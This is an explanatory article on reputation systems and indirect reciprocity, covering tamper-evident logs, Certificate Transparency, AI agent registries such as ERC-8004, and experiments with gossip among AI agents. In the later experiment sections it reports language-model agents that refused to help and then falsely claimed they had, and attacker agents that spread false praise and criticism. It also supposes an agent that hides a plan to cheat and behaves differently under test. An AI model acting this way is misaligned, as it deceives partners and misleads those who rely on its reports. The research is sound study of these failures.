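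Honest newcomers face these dues too. If a tenth of players are new in each round and newcomers cooperate with each other, 18% of pairs contain one newcomer and one established player. These pairs produce half of what they could, so the population loses 9% of its possible income. Milder dues are enough when help is worth more. By the same reasoning, with b = 5 and c = 1, established players need to refuse newcomers only about a quarter of the time, and the loss falls to about 2%.

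Friedman and Resnick proved that no other arrangement can do much better than distrusting newcomers if players occasionally make mistakes or a few are malicious. For example, if players trusted newcomers unless somebody had cheated in the previous round, a single malicious player could make everyone distrust newcomers at any time by cheating.

Charging for each new identity lets people trust newcomers immediately, but the fee keeps out those who would gain little by joining. Requiring real names would also work, but it would harm people who need anonymity, such as members of support groups for stigmatised illnesses. Friedman and Resnick propose "once-in-a-lifetime" identifiers instead. An issuer gives each person a single pseudonym for a given community, and standard encryption techniques keep it separate from the person's real name. People can remain anonymous but can't shed their record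 in that community by taking a new pseudonym. The issuer must be able to tell whether two applicants are the same person.

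## Shared logs and inspectable histories for AI agents

Pei's result shows that cooperation eventually fails if people can erase their own refusals, so a record must prevent deletions. In a tamper-evident log, anyone who checks can detect a later change or deletion. Engineers already use such logs to supervise the companies that certify websites' identities. Since 2025, several groups have proposed or built similar records for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks, buy services and pay each other with little human supervision. These agents often deal with strangers from other organisations, so reputations could be useful to them, and software can read a long record faster than a person can.

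### How a tamper-evident log works

A hash function turns any piece of data into a number of fixed length, often 32 bytes. The same data always produce the same hash, but changing a single letter produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two pieces of data with the same hash, so comparing hashes is as good as comparing the data.

A Merkle tree combines the hashes of all the entries in a log into a single hash, called the root. *RFC 9162*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, gives an example with seven entries. Below, H1 is the hash of entry 1, H12 is the hash of H1 and H2 joined, and so on.

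| Level | Hashes |
|---|---|
| Single entries | H1, H2, H3, H4, H5, H6, H7 |
| Pairs | H12, H34, H56 |
| Larger groups | H1234, H567 |
| Root | H1234567 |

The log's operator signs the root together with the number of entries. Changing any entry would change its hash and every hash above it, including the root.

An inclusion proof shows that a particular entry is in the log. For entry 4, it works as follows:

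1. The reader hashes entry 4 to get H4.
2. The operator supplies H3. The reader hashes H3 and H4 together to get H34.
3. The operator supplies H12, from which the reader gets H1234.
4. The operator supplies H567, from which the reader gets the root. If this matches the signed root, entry 4 is in the log.

Each additional hash doubles the number of entries a proof can cover. In a log of 2^20 entries, or about a million, a proof needs 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes in total. For a billion entries, it needs 30 hashes, or 960 bytes.

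A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added entries to the log. Suppose a reader saved the root, H1234, when the log had four entries. The operator now supplies H567, and the reader combines the two hashes and compares the result with the new signed root. If the operator had altered one of the first four entries, the new root would not depend on H1234, and the operator could not find any hash that would combine with H1234 to give that root. For 2^20 entries, a consistency proof needs at most 21 hashes.

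### Certificate Transparency

Certificate Transparency applies this design to the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Certificate authorities issue them, and a single careless or hacked authority can let an attacker impersonate any site. As Cloudflare recounts in *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), hackers broke into the Dutch authority DigiNotar in 2011 and issued hundreds of certificates with its keys, which prompted the development of Certificate Transparency. Many browsers now reject a certificate unless at least two logs have promised to include it, so authorities have to log what they issue. Site owners can search the logs for certificates they never requested.

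A dishonest operator could still keep two versions of a log and show one to Alice and the other to Charlie. Both would receive valid proofs, and neither version would ever shrink. To detect this "split view", Alice and Charlie have to compare the signed roots they received. *Efficient Gossip Protocols for Verifying the Consistency of Certificate Logs* (2015) describes the two cases. If the roots differ but the logs have the same number of entries, the two signatures prove that the operator cheated. If the numbers differ, Alice and Charlie ask for a consistency proof, which the operator can't produce.

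Engineers call this comparison gossip. Unlike with gossip about people, Charlie doesn't have to trust Alice to report honestly, because he can check the operator's signatures himself.

Millions of users can't easily compare the roots they see directly, so *Think Global, Act Local* (2020) assigns this task to "witnesses". A witness stores the last root it saw and signs the next one only after checking a proof that the two are consistent. In *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, Valsorda describes a directory of encryption keys whose users accept a root only if two of three witnesses have signed it. Any two pairs of witnesses share a member, so the operator can't get two versions approved unless at least one witness signs both. If three of ten signatures were enough, two groups with no members in common could each approve a different version in good faith.

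Witnesses don't check whether log entries are true. Many witnesses may also depend on the same operator, which makes them less independent. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* reports 15 witness devices held by trusted custodians, but a single organisation operates the network and stakes its reputation on it.

### What a shared log adds to indirect reciprocity

If Alice and Charlie both start by considering everyone good, read a complete log in order and apply the same assessment rule, they will reach the same opinion of everybody. Opinion agreement, h_G, then rises to 1, as under public assessment, but without a central judge. They can also work out whether each refusal was justified, which is difficult under the "standing" rule when part of the history is missing.

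Even occasional use of a shared log could help stabilize a reputation norm. In Kawakatsu and colleagues' model, stern judging became stable with b = 5 and c = 1 when people consulted a single source about one time in three. A log can serve as that source if everyone who reads it reaches the same verdict.

Readers of a shared log can agree on what happened and still disagree about a donor's reputation, because they may apply different rules to the same entries. For example, image scoring counts a justified refusal to help against the donor, while simple standing does not.

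### False and missing entries

A valid inclusion proof shows that nobody has changed an entry since it was written, but the entry may have been false from the start. Random falsehoods do limited harm. Under Glynatsi and colleagues' formula, if helping has a benefit of b = 5 and a cost of c = 1, and there are no other errors, discriminating remains stable until 40% of public verdicts are wrong. Deliberate falsehoods are more dangerous, because a defector who can buy a false report of a good deed for less than c does better by lying than by helping.

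Logs may also omit relevant acts. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) presents a system for logging what AI agents do. The system protects events that reach the recorder, but the paper explicitly excludes completeness from its goals, so some events may never be recorded.

Suppose that every good deed reaches the log but only a fraction u of refusals do. A donor who refuses saves c but loses b if the refusal is logged, so helping is the better choice when u is greater than c/b. With b = 5 and c = 1, that threshold is one in five. A log can therefore miss most refusals and still sustain cooperation, but not if donors write their own entries and omit every refusal.

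Certificate Transparency largely avoids this problem because a site has to show its certificate to browsers, which can reject it if nobody has logged it. Someone who refuses to help has nothing to show. A log could record requests instead, and readers could count a request as refused if no help arrived by a deadline. But Bob could then damage Alice's reputation by logging requests that she never received or couldn't meet.

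### An agent registry in use

ERC-8004 (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) is a proposed standard for AI agents on Ethereum and compatible blockchains, which are public ledgers that many computers maintain together. It has three registries: one for identities, one for feedback from clients and one for independent checks of an agent's work. The first two went live on Ethereum in January 2026. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected all the registry entries on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026 and found no deployment of the third registry.

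| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Records with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left once flagged reviews are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
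| Median cost of lifting an agent's score above 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose accounts received their first money from the same source. Shared funding doesn't prove coordination, since a platform might fund accounts for many unrelated customers. But the largest groups also gave the same scores and labels to one agent after another, which looks more like automation than independent opinion.

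The scores are hard to interpret. Some people on Ethereum used the label "review" for ratings out of 5 and others used it for ratings out of 100, so a 4 could be excellent or terrible. The registry's built-in summary is a plain average, and scores can be almost any size. The most-rated agent had 1,552 records averaging 99.9, but a single score of about −155,000 would have reduced that average to zero. Even if scores were capped at 100, one perfect rating would raise the typical agent's average above 90.

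On Base, the median agent had received $0.70 in payments, about 259 times the cost of manipulating its score, so a false report costs far less than most honest work.

These figures describe the raw registry. Its designers expected outside services to filter reviewers and calculate better scores, but according to Xiong and colleagues, such a system for rating reviewers doesn't exist yet. *AgentValve* (2026) adds that the registry doesn't limit how much an agent can lose by basing payments directly on such scores.

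The 2025 draft was stricter about who could rate an agent. An agent that accepted a task would authorise the client to rate it afterwards. The contracts now in use accept ratings from any account except those of the agent's owner and operators. The earlier rule would have stopped strangers from rating an agent, though the agent could still have authorised its allies to do so.

Xiong and colleagues recommend requiring evidence of a payment or task, using medians instead of averages, and making influence more expensive when more money is at stake. Evidence of payment would stop the easiest lies, but two colluding agents could pass the same money back and forth to produce genuine receipts for work that nobody did.

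### Other proposals and legal duties

Most systems for recording what AI agents do are still drafts or prototypes. *Right to History* (2026) proposes a log modelled on Certificate Transparency for the actions that agents take on a computer. *Agent Flight Recorder* mentions a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes internet standards, for a common log format in which hashes link each entry to the one before. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) describes a system that stores evidence of an AI system's policy decisions, but it has no public service, gossip or witnesses, so auditors would have to compare copies themselves to rule out a split view.

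The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically, and it requires the companies that provide or use them to keep the logs for at least six months. These duties had not taken effect by early December 2026. They don't include publishing the logs, so other agents couldn't use the logs to judge an agent they hadn't dealt with before.

### Who reads the log

Laurie and colleagues stress that logs don't detect wrongly issued certificates themselves, so somebody has to check the logs. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a certificate authority called Fina issued twelve unauthorised certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a Cloudflare service that looks up domain names. Fina said they were for internal testing, and Cloudflare found no evidence of misuse. The certificates appeared in public logs, but Cloudflare noticed them only when outsiders drew attention to them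 in September 2025, even though it runs logs itself and alerts customers to suspicious certificates. Its system didn't send alerts for numerical addresses, and its staff had too many certificates to review by hand.

Too many alerts can also make people stop reading them. Yang and Nakarikanti report in *Certificate Transparency Monitoring is now generally available* that Cloudflare monitors logs for more than 650,000 customer domains. One customer turned the alerts off after receiving many about routine renewals. Cloudflare now filters out certificates it issued itself.

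Site owners have a selfish reason to look for false certificates in their own names. In a reputation log, Alice has a similar reason to look for false complaints about herself, but none to look for false praise. False praise harms her future partners, but each of them would rather someone else checked for it. The second-order free-rider problem therefore remains, and it is worst for false praise, which is the kind of false entry defectors want most.

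Checking one entry also takes much less work than checking a person's history. Alice can prove with 640 bytes that a log of a million entries includes her good deed from yesterday, but this doesn't prove that she hasn't refused to help anyone since. In current logs, according to Valsorda, an inclusion proof doesn't show that an entry is the latest one about someone, and a reader who wants all the relevant entries has to download the whole log. Valsorda and colleagues are working on an index that readers could verify without that download.

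### Whether a record still describes the same agent

A person's record usually describes the person who presents it, but an agent's may not, because its operator can copy the agent, replace its language model or sell it. In the *ERC-8004* discussion forum, an AI developer objected that an agent's registered identity doesn't include its language model, although changing the model can greatly change the agent's behaviour.

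Agent Name Service ties an agent's identity to an internet domain. In *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)*, Courtney, Narajala and colleagues (2026) propose that a registrar check who owns the domain, issue a certificate for a name that includes a version number, and record registrations and later changes in a tamper-evident log. Readers could then see that version 2 has replaced version 1 and decide how far to trust the old record.

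The Linux Foundation (2026) announced in June that it intended to launch the Agent Name Service. By November the project had launched, with seven specification documents, eleven supporting organisations and some early use, according to 3BL Media's *Linux Foundation Welcomes Agent Name Service To Bring* (2026). According to the project's site, Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents*, the specifications are still drafts, and applications decide what an agent may do. The log would record agents' identities but not their conduct. China published its first set of standards for connecting agents in July 2026, which 卢 (2026), in *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布*, likens to giving AI an identity card.

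A version number helps only if the operator changes it whenever the agent's behaviour might change. An operator who rents a language model from another company may not know when that company has updated it.

If many copies of an AI agent share one identity, partners can learn about all of them from any one, but a single faulty copy can ruin the reputation of the rest. Giving each copy its own identity lets the operator discard those with bad records and start again, as with other easily replaced pseudonyms.

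An ERC-8004 identity is a token, so its owner can also transfer it to someone else, and its feedback stays attached. If everyone else helps only those with good public reputations, a defector who buys a good record receives help once on average, worth b, before it first refuses someone. With b = 5, such a buyer would pay up to 5 for the record, and an honest agent leaving the market would have little reason not to sell. Readers can see a transfer on the blockchain and treat the new owner as a newcomer, but they can't see a private sale of the account's password or of the company that owns it. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) includes ownership transfers, but not all transfers are sales of a reputation. On Base, for example, one platform's account registered 6,975 identities and transferred nearly all of them to different users.

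### Inspecting a program instead of a history

An agent's history shows what it did in the situations it encountered, but not what it would do in others, which its program might show. Suppose an agent has completed 300 small jobs honestly. If it had the same independent chance of cheating each time, we could be 95% confident that this chance was below 1%. But an agent that was waiting for a large job to cheat on would have the same history.

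Someone might find such a plan in a short script, but nobody can reliably find it by reading the billions of numbers that make up a language model. A buyer could run a copy of the agent on test cases, but this only produces another history, and the agent might behave differently in a test. The buyer also needs evidence that the program they inspect is the one that will do the work. ERC-8004's third registry could hold such evidence, including certificates from secure hardware.

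If each log entry contains a hash of the program that acted, readers can tell which actions came from the same version without seeing the program itself.

### Privacy, permanence and collusion

Logs reveal who deals with whom. Laurie and colleagues warn that outsiders can discover unpublicised domain names in certificate logs, and that a user who asks a log for a proof reveals which site they are visiting. A full record of agents' requests could likewise reveal a company's suppliers and plans.

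Valsorda's directory hides email addresses behind codes that only the operator can compute. When a user asks for deletion, the operator can't remove the entries but can stop giving out the code, so nobody new can find them. This protects privacy, but in a reputation log it would have the same effect as deletion, and a defector could request it after every refusal. *Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts the details of each event by default and allows disclosure of selected events, so an agent's operator could disclose only the favourable ones. Preventing this would at least require telling readers how many relevant entries they can't see.

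A permanent log doesn't have to exclude agents forever for one failure. If 5% of intended help fails, 99.4% of honest agents will have failed at least once after 100 attempts, so a rule against dealing with any agent that has ever failed would exclude nearly all of them. Under simple standing or stern judging, a later good deed restores a good reputation even though the old entry remains. ERC-8004 also lets reviewers withdraw feedback, which marks the record as withdrawn without deleting it. But nobody can make readers forgive an agent, and if they all rely on the same false accusation, the accused agent loses all its partners at once.

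An operator might collude with enough witnesses to maintain a split view, or reviewers might agree to praise each other. A truthful log can also help agents cooperate at other people's expense. For example, sellers who had agreed to keep prices high could use it to find out who had undercut them and refuse to deal with that seller.

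## Experiments with reputation and gossip among AI agents

The registries of AI agents hold few records of real work, so most evidence on how such agents respond to reputations comes from simulated games with two kinds of agent. A language-model agent reads a written description of the game and of what has happened so far, then replies with a decision. A reinforcement learner starts with no knowledge of the game and learns by trial and error which actions earn more. This section groups the experiments by what agents could see: nothing about their partner, their own past encounters, gossip, or a public record.

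### Strangers with no information

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, had groups of nine language-model agents play the donation game with b = 5 and c = 1. They tested eight models and ran each condition five times. Each pair met once in 36 rounds, so no agent could repay a partner directly. Each agent was a donor only four times. The prompt described the agent as self-interested, far-sighted and rational, and the game as continuing indefinitely.

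In the condition without gossip, donors knew nothing about how a recipient had treated others, and agents running on six of the eight models never helped. Those on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite helped 8% of the time and those on GPT-4o Mini 36%.

Zhu and colleagues state that defection is the only equilibrium in this condition, even if the game never ends. Kandori's and Ellison's work on contagious punishment suggests otherwise. The proof depends on the assumption that other agents' strategies use only public information. If A refuses B, nobody else finds out, so A loses nothing later. But B knows, and under contagious punishment B would refuse C, who might then refuse A. A would then lose a benefit even though no pair had met twice. The agents in the experiment could have behaved this way, because their prompts included a memory of their own encounters.

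Ellison's proof doesn't completely settle the matter, because it covers a fixed group whose members keep meeting at random. Nine agents form only 36 pairs, so the game described in the prompt, which never repeats a pair, could go on forever only with an endless supply of new partners. Among them, a chain of refusals might never get back to A. The claim is correct for strategies that use only public information, but not for every strategy in a fixed group. The models' refusals show that they didn't adopt contagious punishment, but not that it couldn't have worked.

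### Own encounters and the choice of partners

Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) let agents meet again and choose whom to meet in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*. In their system, RepuNet, each agent keeps a written opinion of every agent it has dealt with or heard about, and a score from −1 to 1. Agents use these opinions to decide whether to keep or cut a connection. After an encounter, they can gossip about their partner.

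The researchers ran 20 agents on GPT-4o mini in three settings: a prisoner's dilemma, a voluntary energy-saving programme, and an investment game in which a trustee could break an agreement about sharing the proceeds. They then removed parts of the system. The table gives average cooperation over the last five rounds of five runs.

| What agents had | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
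|---|---|---|---|
| Reputations and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputations from own encounters only | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip, but no stored reputations | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Gossip added only two to four percentage points. An agent that remembers its partners and can leave the bad ones doesn't need much information from third parties, and in a network of 20 it will often meet the same partners again. Much of the effect may therefore come from direct reciprocity and partner choice. Similarly, in an earlier simulation, the gossips' motives hardly mattered once agents could choose their partners.

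The prompts also gave some of the agents a preference for collective welfare, so the experiment doesn't show that purely selfish agents would build the same network. About 90% of the gossip in the energy-saving setting was positive. Praise can help agents find good partners, but defectors lose little if other agents don't criticize them.

### Public gossip

In the main condition of the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, the recipient posted a message about the donor after each round, and every agent could read it. The recipient chose one of five tones (praising, neutral, mocking, complaining or critical) and wrote up to 150 words. Donors were told that the message would stay in a permanent log.

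Some runs changed one feature. In one variant, agents knew which round would be the last. A donor in the last round has no future reputation to protect, so it should refuse to help. The donor in the round before then gains nothing from a good reputation either, and the same reasoning extends back to the first round. In two other variants, recipients could send only a 0 or a 1, and the agents shared an understanding that 1 meant approval in only one of them. The table shows how often donors helped.

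| Model | No gossip | Gossip | Gossip, known last round | 0 or 1, agreed meaning | 0 or 1, no agreed meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 82% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 2% | 99% | 20% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0% | 73% | 0% | 56% | 3% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0% | 69% | 0% | 36% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0% | 94% | 0% | 100% | 87% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% | 96% | 100% | 99% |
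| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 54% | 81% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 0% | 47% | 26% |

Gossip increased cooperation for every model. Zhu and colleagues class the first four as reasoning models and the others as chat models, and argue that reasoning models follow incentives more closely. The two groups differ mainly when cooperation isn't in an agent's interest. With gossip and no known end, both groups helped about 86% of the time on average. With a known end, the reasoning models almost never helped, while GPT-4o Mini and LLaMA 4 Maverick often did. RepuNet's main results come from GPT-4o Mini, which seems an unusually poor guide to how agents respond to incentives.

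The reasoning models also helped more when the future mattered more. Zhu and colleagues varied the discount factor, γ, which is the weight of the next encounter relative to the present one. In theory, cooperation needs γ to be at least c/b, or 0.2 here. DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner never helped at γ = 0.1, helped 80% of the time at 0.5 and always helped at 0.99.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that binary signals can't replace open messages, but the evidence is weak for signals with an agreed meaning. Four models did worse with these signals than with open messages, though with only five runs each, the margins of error are wide. Gemini's results of 60% and 47%, for example, have standard errors of 22 and 20 points. The effect of having no agreed meaning is much clearer, since o4-mini fell from 99% to 20%. A donor in one of those runs reasoned that a signal with no agreed meaning couldn't bring any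 future help. Users of the blockchain registry had a milder form of this problem when they mixed ratings out of 5 with ratings out of 100.

Gossip, in the form of public reviews, also helped in a simulated market with six sellers and six buyers. When all the agents ran on DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner, reviews raised the share of high-quality goods from 11% to 99%. With o4-mini, the share rose only from 82% to 83%, because sellers were already offering good quality.

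### Why honest gossip was an equilibrium

The proof that gossip can support cooperation uses an example strategy in which donors help anyone who hasn't been reported for defecting, and recipients truthfully report what each donor did. This strategy has the same flaw as image scoring, because a donor who refuses to help a reported defector also gets a bad report. The donor therefore does better to help the defector whenever γ is above c/b. Ignoring those refusals, as simple standing does, would fix the strategy.

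Truthful reporting is an equilibrium in the proof only because a recipient's report does not affect the recipient's own payoff, so recipients neither gain nor lose by lying. Recipients had no stronger incentive to be honest in the simulations by Számadó and colleagues, where honesty disappeared through drift.

The language models did not go through generations in which they could drift, and most of their messages were accurate enough to be useful. But one recipient running on Gemini praised a donor for cooperating when the donor had refused, and one running on Qwen condemned a donor who had helped.

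### Liars and false self-reports

Zhu and colleagues also added two attackers who always defected, praised each other and falsely criticised everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than the attackers. The researchers attribute this to agents checking public messages against their own experience.

Such checks can't have let an agent use its own experience of an attacker to decide how to treat that attacker, because the two met only once. But the agent could learn that an attacker was a liar, for example by helping it and then reading the attacker's claim that the agent had refused. The design also limited the lying. Only recipients posted messages, and the two attackers met once, so at most one of the four messages about an attacker's refusals could come from its accomplice. A larger group of liars, or one that could post at will, would be a harder test.

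In another variant, donors could also report on themselves. DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner and o4-mini still helped at least 94% of the time and nearly always reported truthfully. But cooperation was 15% for LLaMA 4 Maverick, down from 94% in the main runs, and zero for Qwen, down from 69%. Agents running on these two models often refused to help and then reported that they had. One Qwen donor argued that with no track record to go on, future partners might not know whom to believe. Zhu and colleagues describe their system as robust to such lies for most models, but cooperation collapsed in three of the eight when self-reports were allowed.

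### Gossip among reinforcement learners

Wu and Silva varied how far gossip travelled among reinforcement learners. In their prisoner's dilemma, 15 agents sat at randomly assigned tables of five each round. Each agent made one choice and played it against everyone at its table. An agent's opinion of a tablemate rose if the tablemate cooperated and fell if the tablemate defected while the agent cooperated. It didn't change if both defected. Agents then averaged their opinions with those of others within a certain distance.

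The agents learned to defect when they had no reputations, but with reputations they cooperated in about 95% of rounds, whether gossip reached only nearby agents or the whole population. Wu and Silva suggest that the reach of gossip made little difference because each agent saw four others in every round and soon knew most of the population first-hand. They report no condition without gossip for this game, so we can't tell whether gossip was necessary.

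How far gossip spread mattered more in Harvest, a game in which ten agents gather apples that stop growing back if the agents strip an area bare. Agents can also fire a beam that temporarily removes another agent from play. The average agent collected roughly 50 apples without reputations and more than 110 with them, even when nobody gossiped. The total rose somewhat as gossip spread further. Gossip also made careful harvesting more consistent from run to run.

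However, these agents received their own reputation as part of their reward. In the prisoner's dilemma, a defector among cooperators gains 1 per round from the game, but its reputation falls from about 1 to about −1, which takes 2 per round from its reward. Cooperating therefore earns more reward even if nobody treats defectors differently. The experiment shows that agents will work for a good reputation when the designer rewards it directly, whereas under indirect reciprocity the reward has to come from other agents' help. The reputation in the reward was also an average of everyone's opinions, even in the condition without gossip, and the agents always gossiped truthfully.

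Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026), in *The Reciprocity Gradient*, trained an agent on its game payoffs alone. This is difficult because an action affects the agent's payoff indirectly. An agent helps, the recipient sends a signal about it, the signal changes the agent's reputation, and a third agent then decides how much to help. Ordinary methods try to learn this connection from payoffs that arrive much later. Lin and colleagues instead had the agent use only public observations to model how the others act and judge. It could then calculate how a small change in its own behaviour would affect their reactions and, through them, its own payoff.

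In the main test, some of the other agents never helped, and the rest helped more when both their own reputation and their partner's were high. The learner had to help the right partners and praise the right donors, since praise made those donors more generous. It earned 99% of what it would have earned under full cooperation. Agents trained with two standard learning methods ended up almost never helping anyone.

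The learner's payoff fell to 79% of the benchmark when the same donor and recipient could meet only once. It still chose carefully whom to help, but it sent the same signal about everybody. It now judged each donor only after that donor's one chance to help it, so an accurate signal mostly benefited others. In training, its signals affected its own payoff only a fifth as strongly as before. This is the free-rider problem that Suzuki and Kimura described, and it appeared even though nothing was deducted from the learner's payoff for sending a signal.

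The other agents followed fixed rules, so the experiment tests whether a newcomer can learn to fit into a population that already has a reputation system, not whether a population of learners would develop one.

### Public records

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) ran an early test of language-model agents that could see records of how other agents had behaved. Strategies passed from one generation of agents to the next, and cooperation could emerge even though the game had a known end. According to Zhu and colleagues, the result depended on favourable starting conditions and covered only a few models.

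More information about a partner's past doesn't necessarily help language models cooperate. *CoopEval* (2026) compared several ways of sustaining cooperation and found that reputation worked significantly less well than having the same agents play each other repeatedly. Adding higher-order information about a partner's past made reputation slightly less effective, although in theory such information distinguishes justified refusals from selfish ones. The models also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history. The wording may partly explain these results, since *CoopEval* tested only one way of describing the histories in language.

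Reinforcement learners can also cooperate when they see only some of their partners' reputations. In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied agents who see a partner's reputation with probability q and otherwise assume that it is good. They proved that discriminating is stable under image scoring if γq > c/b, which is Nowak's condition with q multiplied by the discount factor γ. With b = 5, c = 1 and γ = 0.5, agents would need to know more than 40% of reputations, compared with 20% without discounting.

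In one simulation, 100 agents started as defectors and learned to discriminate, with q = 0.9 and γ = 0.999. But the agents were required to refuse bad recipients, so they learned only how to treat good ones. This requirement removes the main difficulty with image scoring, because agents free to choose would also help bad recipients whenever γq > c/b. The same objection does not apply to a separate result on the leading eight norms. When agents know nearly all reputations, each of these norms is stable if γ > c/b, and agents who started as defectors could learn each of the eight strategies.

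### What carries over to real agents

The language-model results depend heavily on the prompt. In the main runs by Zhu and colleagues, the prompt included the payoffs, the discount factor, the agent's goal and an instruction to check whether deviating would increase the agent's payoff. Real agents seldom get such instructions. Removing the passages on equilibrium reasoning raised Gemini's cooperation from 60% to 91% and lowered LLaMA's from 94% to 58%. Removing Kimi's memory of its earlier reflections lowered its cooperation from 73% to zero. These changes are as large as many of the differences between models, so the ranking of models deserves little weight. The general effect of gossip is better supported because it appeared in all eight models.

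All eight models date from 2024 or 2025, and stronger ones have since replaced them. If better reasoning makes agents follow incentives more closely, newer agents should more reliably cooperate when a good reputation benefits them and defect when it doesn't, though this is an extrapolation from a few older models.

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the language models they used probably absorbed human assumptions about praise and punishment from their training text. *Do AI Agents Gossip?* (2026) compared online forums for AI agents with a human one and found that agents reproduce some features of gossip without anyone scripting it, such as sharing information and upholding norms. It found less evidence of the back-and-forth in which people negotiate a judgment. This could be a weakness if agents accept the first judgment they read.

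Small groups with a single message board also avoid much of what makes indirect reciprocity difficult. Every agent in the nine-agent groups read the same messages, so their opinions could differ only because they interpreted the messages differently or had different encounters. The experiment therefore can't show how much gossip agents would need if messages reached only some of them. Zhu and colleagues put the whole log into each prompt, which was possible because it never held more than 36 messages. They note that this wouldn't work for a large population and suggest retrieving only the messages about the current partner. But an agent would also need messages about the partner's partners to judge whether a refusal was justified.

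Recipients in Zhu and colleagues' experiment couldn't free ride, because the prompt required each of them to post a message. In RepuNet, agents could choose whether to gossip. Neither experiment reduced agents' payoffs for observing or reporting, and neither gave them a log in which they could verify what a donor had done. Zhu and colleagues kept a permanent log of messages, but it included false messages as well as true ones. Vallinder and Hughes, and *CoopEval*, gave agents records of past conduct, but the experimenters supplied these directly, so the results don't show whether agents would keep or check such records themselves.
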